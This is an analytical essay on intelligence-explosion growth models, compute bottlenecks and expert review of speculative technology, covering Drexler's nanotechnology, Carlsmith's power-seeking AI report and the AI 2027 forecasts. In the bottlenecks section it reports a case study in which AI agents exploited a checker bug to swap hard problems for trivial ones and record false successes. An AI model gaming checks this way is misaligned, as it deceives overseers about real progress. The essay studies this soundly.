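Suppose S is tripling every year when AI takes over, and a is 1. If b is 0.5, progress is ten times as fast after about 1.6 years, and S becomes infinite after 1.8 years. If b is 1.5, S rises only about 42-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold if it had kept tripling. S can't actually become infinite, so the formula must stop applying at some point. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows when.

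Researchers can estimate the ratio r = a/b from historical growth rates. When software and research labour both grow at steady rates, the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the borderline. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else ran short, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

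The data are too uncertain to determine whether r is above or below the borderline. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training. If research effort triples each year, the lower figure gives an r of 0.83 and the higher one an r of 2.1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback from AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

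### When computing power is the scarce input

AI researchers also need computers to run their experiments, and the model above ignores this. Economists often describe production from two inputs with the formula

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power and L is labour, all set to 1 at the start. The weight α measures how much computing power matters at that point, and ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, they are poor substitutes. As L grows without limit, L^ρ then shrinks to zero, and with K still at 1, Y can't exceed

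α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights and a ρ of −1, the formula becomes 1/(½ + ½/L), so even unlimited labour only doubles the pace. Amdahl's law gives the same result for a project that spends half its time waiting. With a ρ of −0.2, the maximum speed-up is 2⁵, or 32 times. The table gives the speed-up for other values, with equal weights and fixed computing power.

| ρ | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
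|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No cap |

The cap also depends heavily on the weights. If a company divides its budget efficiently, α is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds is computing power, the cap for a ρ of −0.2 falls from 32 to about 7.6.

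A cap on research speed still allows a burst of rapid progress. Suppose unlimited labour makes research 32 times as fast, b is 0.5, and software had been tripling every year. In the first six months, software would improve as much as it would have in about four years at the old rate. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, and after about 1.8 years progress would slow to its old pace, with software roughly a thousand times better than at the start.

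Tasks that only people can do create a similar cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes greater efficiency, which gets more AI labour from the same computers, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that need a human. If people must do a tenth of the work at their old speed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 10, however efficient the AI becomes. If greater capability halves that share, the limit rises to 20. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show whether an intelligence explosion would continue if computing power ran short.

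### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If σ is above 1, the inputs are good substitutes and adding labour alone can raise output without limit, but if σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps output.

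Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power is a good substitute for researchers, companies should buy so much more of it that it takes up a larger share of their budgets. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern and estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r is above 1.

Another version of the estimate counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that researchers learn most from experiments nearly as large as the biggest AI models. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers' pay because the models have grown so quickly. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting more expensive, it apparently can't do without it. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate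 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, AI can't produce an explosion on a fixed stock of computers unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find it implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

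The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, and a constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong. The problem is worse for the second value, because a fixed ratio means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data.

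### The case for weaker bottlenecks

Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against basing ρ on estimates from the rest of the economy. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4 and a cap of about 6. Forethought objects that such estimates usually come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AI systems doing research could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey, eight AI researchers considered a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one. Their median guess was that progress would be six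 times as fast as with researchers of median ability.

Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same computers. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that the number of these doesn't grow. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can run fewer of these large experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of computing power.

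This is good evidence that more large experiments aren't strictly necessary, but computing power and the number of researchers were both rising throughout the decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some algorithms may therefore be useful only on larger computers. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T stays at 100, better algorithms raise capability until A reaches 100, and after that they add nothing. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

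Forethought's estimate that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 rests largely on judgement rather than measurement. Its author talked to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, judged a cap below 10 implausible, and worked back to a value of ρ. This is a reasonable way to check a formula borrowed from manufacturing. According to the note, it makes little difference early in an intelligence explosion where ρ falls in this range, but the table shows that with a thousand times the labour, progress is already three times as fast at a ρ of 0 as at −0.2.

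The note's final estimate is a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. That wide range is appropriate, given how little anyone knows about ρ.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack adequate support. He gives five reasons for doubt, including diminishing returns. He also criticises a calculation by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*.

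In Bostrom's model, the speed of a system's progress equals the effort put into improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. If constant effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months, each unit of effort must produce gains proportional to its current ability. If the system then supplies its own effort, also in proportion to its ability, the speed of progress is proportional to the square of its ability, which leads to an explosion. *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, reports his reply that hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence over the past fifty years, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

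Thorstad is right to question Bostrom's premise. The research effort behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, wasn't constant either. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining this doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s.

However, diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. In the model, progress can accelerate whenever a is greater than b, even if b is well above zero. Moore's law illustrates this. Over roughly four decades, chips improved about a millionfold while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Dividing the logarithms, 13.8 by 2.9, gives an r of nearly 5. If the number of chip designers could have grown in proportion to the quality of chips, progress would have accelerated even though new ideas were getting harder to find. But each generation of chips also needed expensive new factories, which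 more designers couldn't replace.

Whether gains in intelligence look small also depends on how people measure intelligence. A chess program's rating may rise by equal steps each time its computing power doubles, which looks like slow progress on one scale and fast progress on another. The feedback depends on how much more research the improved system can do. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration is the same whichever scale they use for capability.

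These replies address a stronger claim than Thorstad makes, that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. He asks for strong evidence for a very ambitious hypothesis, and estimates of r on both sides of 1 don't yet supply it.

### Seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list seven bottlenecks that could slow progress beyond human-level AI, and developments that might counter them. They leave open how strong each is.

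| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models outgrow the supply of good training data | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need less data |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't keep growing fast enough | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods never reach human-level ability | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
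| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world, large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can judge superhuman work quickly and reliably | Automated tests, open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

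They think harder research may be only a minor obstacle, because a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks, while training people takes years. But more researchers wouldn't shorten experiments that take a fixed time, which also limit discovery in biology. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation needed a new training run of that length, no amount of labour could produce more than four generations a year. Developers can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

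A growth model assumes that more research makes better software, which makes it easy to overlook that a self-improving system needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. The automated checker recorded successes even though the agents were making no progress on the mathematics. In the same way, an AI could raise its own test scores for many generations without getting better at research.

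Genewein and colleagues illustrate the abstraction barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity. But like Luuk's Archimedes, the model would lack later observations as well as later theory, so a fairer test would supply the observations and withhold only the theory.

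Political obstacles are already measurable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition got at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations matter much less if AI can progress through better software alone, without more computing power.

### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues turned the growth model into a rough test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. In past data, tripling a model's effective training compute raised its score by about 7 points. Algorithms have roughly tripled in efficiency each year, while research inputs have also tripled. For progress to sustain itself without growing inputs, a 7-point gain would have to triple research effort on its own, which is about 15% more effort per point.

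They estimate the actual figure at around 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold gain.

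The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if it is right, it covers only human work, which is one part of research. If labour counts for a third of research effort and ρ is 0, quadrupling labour raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% a point. The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. It assumes an r of 1, but with Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8%, below the 9% a point that the self-reported figure implies. That 9% is also an average over the whole period, and recent models may have added more per point than earlier ones.

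Chan and colleagues also conclude that the gains haven't reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

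Measures of output are hard to compare. Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is twice the productivity gain its staff reported. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, since an engineer can merge many lines that make little difference to the next model.

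OpenAI's data are similarly mixed. In July 2026 the company said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the models worth using, but it measures an input to research rather than the resulting progress. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In his September 2026 post *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. A laboratory could automate much of its routine coding without speeding up the tasks that limit its progress.

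Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as making existing programs run faster. These gains can run out quickly. If two necessary processes each use half of a model's computing power, eliminating the computing used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends when the parts AI can't improve become the bottleneck. A few months of faster progress would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting explosion.

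Better measurements are already possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A company could also give randomly chosen teams extra labour or computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

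## What expert review has settled and what it has not

Most people can't check a growth model of AI or a calculation about molecular machinery themselves, so they ask what experts made of it. Experts have publicly reviewed several such arguments. They have often found unsupported steps but have rarely settled whether people will be able to build the proposed technology.

### Congress asks about molecular manufacturing

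In December 2003 the US Congress ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether *molecular self-assembly* could be used to make materials and devices. In this process, parts drift together and form a structure without being placed, as water molecules do when they freeze. Drexler's plan is almost the opposite, because arms would carry each molecule to its place. Yet The New Atlantis reports that members of Congress seemed to have Drexler's kind of nanotechnology in mind when they funded the field.

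The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) lists the 23 members of its committee, who included physicists, chemists, a lawyer and a pastor. At a workshop in Washington in February 2005, the committee heard from Drexler, Merkle and Phoenix, and from Eigler, who had spelled out IBM's initials in atoms. The report's list of participants doesn't include Smalley, Jones or Moriarty, who had all criticised Drexler's ideas. Twelve outside reviewers later read a draft of the report, but their comments remain confidential.

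According to Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*, Drexler argued at the workshop that his goal was feasible. Clayton Teague, who headed the office coordinating federal nanotechnology research, replied that he agreed "very much" and that his colleagues all thought the goal was internationally important. David Berube of the University of South Carolina expected the goal to take at least 50 years to reach. The institute called his estimate a guess, as it did everyone else's.

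The committee gave its answer in a chapter called *Molecular Self-Assembly*. It first split the question into one about materials, such as a lump of brass, and one about devices with working parts, such as a brass door lock. Manufacturers already use self-assembly to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors, so the committee answered yes to the question Congress had asked. It then considered the harder question of whether a manufacturing system could build complex products from many components with molecular precision.

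The reason for going beyond simple self-assembly was that it can't correct errors. The chance that a product has a flaw is roughly the sum of the chances of error for each part. The bacterial ribosome, which has about 55 proteins, can assemble itself in a test tube. If each part had a 1% chance of going in wrongly, 58% of products with 55 parts would be flawless, but only about one in 10²⁴ with 5,500 parts would be. Cooling the mixture reduces errors but soon makes assembly too slow.

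Cells and factories limit errors by restricting how parts can move and by removing bad parts between stages. Drexler's arms would also restrict movement, so the committee's reasoning gives some support to his approach over simple self-assembly, but it doesn't show how many errors the arms would make.

### What the committee concluded

The committee wrote that such a factory would need very few errors, very high speed and almost no wasted energy to make large products. It acknowledged that Drexler had given technical arguments for all three and that he used accepted science. But many of the key concepts had not been demonstrated in experiments. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies people would eventually attain, or which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could carry out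 experiments linked to the theoretical models.

This conclusion doesn't quite address Drexler's claim. He offered lower bounds on what a factory could do, which don't require predicting the best performance that people will eventually reach. The committee could have accepted or rejected the bounds by examining his weakest step, the untested chemistry. But the chapter cites *Nanosystems* several times without working through any of its calculations. It also states, without citing a survey, that most nanoscale scientists and engineers think it is too early to predict what such systems could do.

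The committee compared Drexler's work with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and with current studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached orbit, while nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't favour either side. Early rocket designers also had measurements of the quantities that mattered most, which Drexler lacked in 2006.

The committee was more willing to extrapolate from an existing industry. Chipmakers were then producing wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee calculated that if they kept halving the width every five years, they would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, though it warned that the actual course was unpredictable. At that rate the wires would now be under 6 nanometres wide, roughly half the width of the finest wires in today's leading chips. After twenty years, the extrapolation was about five years too optimistic, which is respectable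 for a forecast of this kind.

### How supporters read the result

Drexler summarised the review in a January 2010 post, reprinted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010). By his account, the committee found that the analysis rests on accepted science and "addresses the major technical questions", that calculation alone is not enough, and that research in this direction deserves support. He acknowledged that the report's tone was sceptical. The New Atlantis called his summary fair.

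Drexler is right about the accepted science and the need for experiments, but he reads the other two points too favorably. The committee said he had provided technical arguments, but it did not say that they answered the questions. It also tied funding to the ability to produce experimental demonstrations. Freitas and Merkle's diamond project would have had trouble meeting that condition, since its publications were almost entirely theoretical.

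The Foresight Institute, which promotes Drexler's ideas, also praised the review as "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC", though it thought some advocates might have wanted more. It guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the review committee and the institute's board, had played a big part in the chapter. If so, the review was less independent than it looked.

In a later article, the Foresight Institute claimed that nobody had suggested any flaws in the analysis of molecular manufacturing, though Smalley and Jones both had. The article then cited the committee's call for experiments, but the committee's review can't support the claim because the committee hadn't checked the calculations.

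Despite the call for experiments, no US federal research money had gone towards them by 2010, according to The New Atlantis. In a reply, Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, so the missing US funding can't fully explain the lack of progress. He added that doing chemistry with a microscope tip had proved harder and less useful than expected. Moriarty's experiments in Britain came closest to testing the diamond proposal, but he gave up on diamond after ten months.

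### Whether scientists can endorse untested engineering

Phoenix thinks scientists can show that a designer has misapplied their theories, but the norms of science prevent them from endorsing an untested design like Drexler's. He compares scientists to writers and exploratory engineers to editors. An editor should judge her work by how readers respond, not by whether the writer thinks she improved the text. Supporters spent two decades asking scientists to criticise Drexler's work or accept it, and Phoenix thinks only the request for criticism was reasonable.

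The National Research Council's committee named no specific error, declined to endorse the design and asked for experiments, which is roughly what Phoenix would expect.

In other fields, scientists do endorse machines that nobody has built. In 1990 the board of the US National Science Foundation approved LIGO, a pair of gravitational-wave detectors. They would have to measure changes in length far smaller than a proton, and no instrument had ever detected a gravitational wave. The first version detected no waves in eight years, but an improved version succeeded in 2015. The board could rely on smaller prototypes, which had shown that the method worked and how much noise each part added. Likewise, structural engineers approve a bridge before construction because people have tested the steel and built similar bridges.

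Reviewers can endorse a design that has not been tested as a whole, but for molecular manufacturing they also lack tests of the parts. If a laboratory carried out the main reactions thousands of times with few errors, reviewers could endorse much of the design long before anyone built a factory.

### What it means when reviewers find no errors

Phoenix also counts it in the design's favour that no one has demonstrated an error. How much this should count depends on how likely the reviewers were to notice one. In an experiment published in 1998, the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to referees. The 221 who replied noticed two of the eight on average.

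Suppose an argument has a probability f of containing a serious flaw, and each of n independent reviewers has a probability q of finding the flaw if there is one. If none of them reports a flaw, Bayes' rule gives the remaining probability as

f(1 − q)ⁿ / [f(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − f].

If an argument has a 30% chance of containing a flaw, and each reviewer has a 25% chance of finding a flaw that exists, then three reviewers who find nothing reduce the probability of a flaw to about 15%, and ten reduce it to about 2%. Moriarty thought that very few physicists had read *Nanosystems*. If two had read it and found nothing, the probability would fall only to about 19%. Reviewers with the same training also tend to miss the same things, so the actual reduction is smaller.

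Journal referees face the same difficulty. The peer-reviewed journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* published the theorem about Dr. Ingenia in 2024, but Guerzhoy alleges a flaw in its step from arbitrary distributions to human behaviour.

A referee who specialises in complexity theory could confirm the reduction and trust that the cognitive scientists had described behaviour correctly, while a cognitive scientist could accept the description and trust the mathematics. The referees' comments aren't public, so readers can't tell whether this happened. Publication shows that an editor and a few referees thought the paper worth printing, but not which steps they checked or whether any of them tried to apply the proof to a task that machines can already learn.

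### Twelve reviews of an argument about AI risk

Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, wrote another report whose reviews are much more informative. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021) considers whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. As *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* explains, Carlsmith broke the scenario into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Open Philanthropy published reviews by 12 people, with replies from Carlsmith. An economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public.

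The table gives the probabilities for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. It includes Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, only in the first and last rows, because he divided the rest of the argument differently. It also leaves out one answer to the sixth premise because it probably reflects a misunderstanding.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest reviewer | Highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build highly capable AI that plans and understands power, at an affordable cost | 65% | 10% | Over 99% |
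| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 0.1% | 80% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 10% | 95% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Under 1% | 95% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **0.00002%** | **Over 77%** |

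The first premise is an attainability claim because it specifies a deadline and a cost. The reviewers' median estimate was 70%, close to Carlsmith's, but individual estimates varied widely. The philosopher David Wallace gave 10%, and an anonymous computer scientist gave over 99%, though the wording was ambiguous. Some of this variation may come from different readings of the definition rather than the evidence, since Thorstad and Lifland both wanted a clearer account of what such a system has to understand. All but one of the reviews appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are weak evidence about what experts would say now.

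Reviewers' disagreement about feasibility explains little of their disagreement about risk. Thorstad gave the AI a 75% chance of being feasible, higher than Carlsmith did, but gave the lowest overall risk. Wallace thought the AI much less feasible but put the overall risk at 2%, about 100,000 times Thorstad's estimate. Most of the difference comes from the third and fifth premises. Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment.

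Several reviewers objected to the structure of the argument. If people hesitate to give any step more than 80%, six steps multiply to at most 26%, while three steps can reach 51%. Soares used three steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Both calculations are correct if each probability assumes the earlier steps are true, but people may forget to raise the later probabilities to reflect this. Daniel Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Lifland pointed out that the premises also omit some routes to catastrophe, such as people deploying a system that doesn't look attractive.

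Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the reviewers' objections remained. As a referee, Thorstad had asked for a better argument for *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. That claim was still in dispute years later, when *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examined its leading defences and argued that none supports a version strong enough for the argument about risk.

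### A critique of the AI 2027 model

Kokotajlo and Lifland later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress accelerates dramatically within a few years. A statistical model estimated when AI would become a *superhuman coder*, able to do any programming job better than the best human engineers. Part of the model extrapolated the length of the tasks AI can complete.

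titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, found so many problems that the article kept growing. As *The practical value of flawed models* explains, a main target was the model's use of a "superexponential" curve, in which task length doubles faster and faster. In the version at issue, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, n doublings take

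D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

If the length of task that AI can complete first doubles in D months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time can never exceed 10D. When D is five months, 10 doublings take 33 months, 20 take 44 and 30 take 48, compared with 50, 100 and 150 months at a constant rate. Suppose one forecaster thinks a superhuman coder is 10 doublings away, and another thinks it must handle tasks a thousand times longer than that. The second would expect it only 11 months later than the first. Under this curve, AI could complete tasks of any length after 50 months. The choice of curve largely determines the date, so it needs a good justification, which titotal argued was missing.

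titotal also questioned whether a graph that the team had circulated matched the model, and presented six different stories that all fit the available data. Good agreement with past data therefore can't show which story is right. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a match with the past. This is a fair point where there is a separate reason to expect a change in the trend, such as AI speeding up its own development. But that reason then has to carry the forecast.

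Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and had already released an updated model. titotal thought the update addressed some of the objections but not most. The authors replied that the original was the least bad model available, and that publishing it made their reasoning transparent and let others improve on it. They have a good case for publication, since titotal could criticise the curve only because they had described it. But the least bad model of a poorly understood process can still be too unreliable to justify a predicted date.

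Many people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, though some saw only parts. A later reader ran the model's code and, as they recall in *The practical value of flawed models*, distrusted the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero. That reader still missed many of the other problems that titotal found by examining the model line by line.

Titotal criticized the reasoning behind the forecast. An unsupported forecast can still come true, so the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 wouldn't prove the criticism wrong.

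### How well experts forecast AI

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report were chosen for their knowledge of AI or philosophy, which doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, therefore asked 21 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, to assess the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes this survey, which was similar to the original but added a question about the effect of dividing an argument into many stages. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead, and there is little evidence that they do as well on questions about technology decades ahead.

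Superforecasters and experts have both tended to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

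Past underestimates of benchmark progress are a good reason to distrust experts who expect slow progress on benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence about other forecasts. Someone can underestimate how soon AI will solve olympiad problems and still be right about how soon it will run a laboratory, because high test scores don't remove the delays caused by experiments and regulation.

In the same tournament, superforecasters put the total risk of human extinction by 2100 at about 1% and domain experts put it at about 6%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. One substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. People who do well at this also tend to make better short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they also make better long-range ones. Forecasters who share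 a mistake could also score well.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% in the sceptical group. The institute then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate the most.

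The two groups had mostly different cruxes, so resolving one group's main uncertainty often wouldn't persuade the other. The worried group would learn most from progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or from AI visibly seeking power. People often argue about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, but these weren't strong cruxes for either group. The groups disagreed less when they considered longer periods, so part of their dispute is about timing.

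### Choosing reviewers and questions

Reviewers are most reliable on questions they can answer from the paper itself, such as whether a formula follows from its assumptions, whether the author has overlooked earlier work, or whether an important step has any support. But they can't always check a mathematical proof completely. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly by computer, of the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check everything. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a version that software could verify in full, finishing it in 2014. Where software can check the algebra, human reviewers can spend their time judging whether the definitions fit the real problem.

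Reviewers can't tell by reading whether an untested chemical reaction works, but they can identify the experiment that would settle it. The National Research Council's committee began to do this when it asked for proof-of-principle studies. Reviewers are also poor at predicting when a technology that depends on many such experiments will arrive, and averaging their guesses doesn't replace the missing measurements.

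A panel can judge an argument better if its members together have the kinds of knowledge it draws on. A review of Drexler's plan for building diamond would need a theorist to check the energies, a chemist to look for side reactions and a microscopist who has worked with a microscope tip. In 2005, the microscopist might have warned that hardly anyone could image a diamond surface. Critics also belong on the panel, or should at least give evidence to it.

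Each reviewer should say which steps they checked and give a probability for each disputed one. Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities, so we can see that Thorstad and Wallace disagreed mainly about safety and control rather than feasibility. If the author's replies are also public, later readers can see which objections the author answered.
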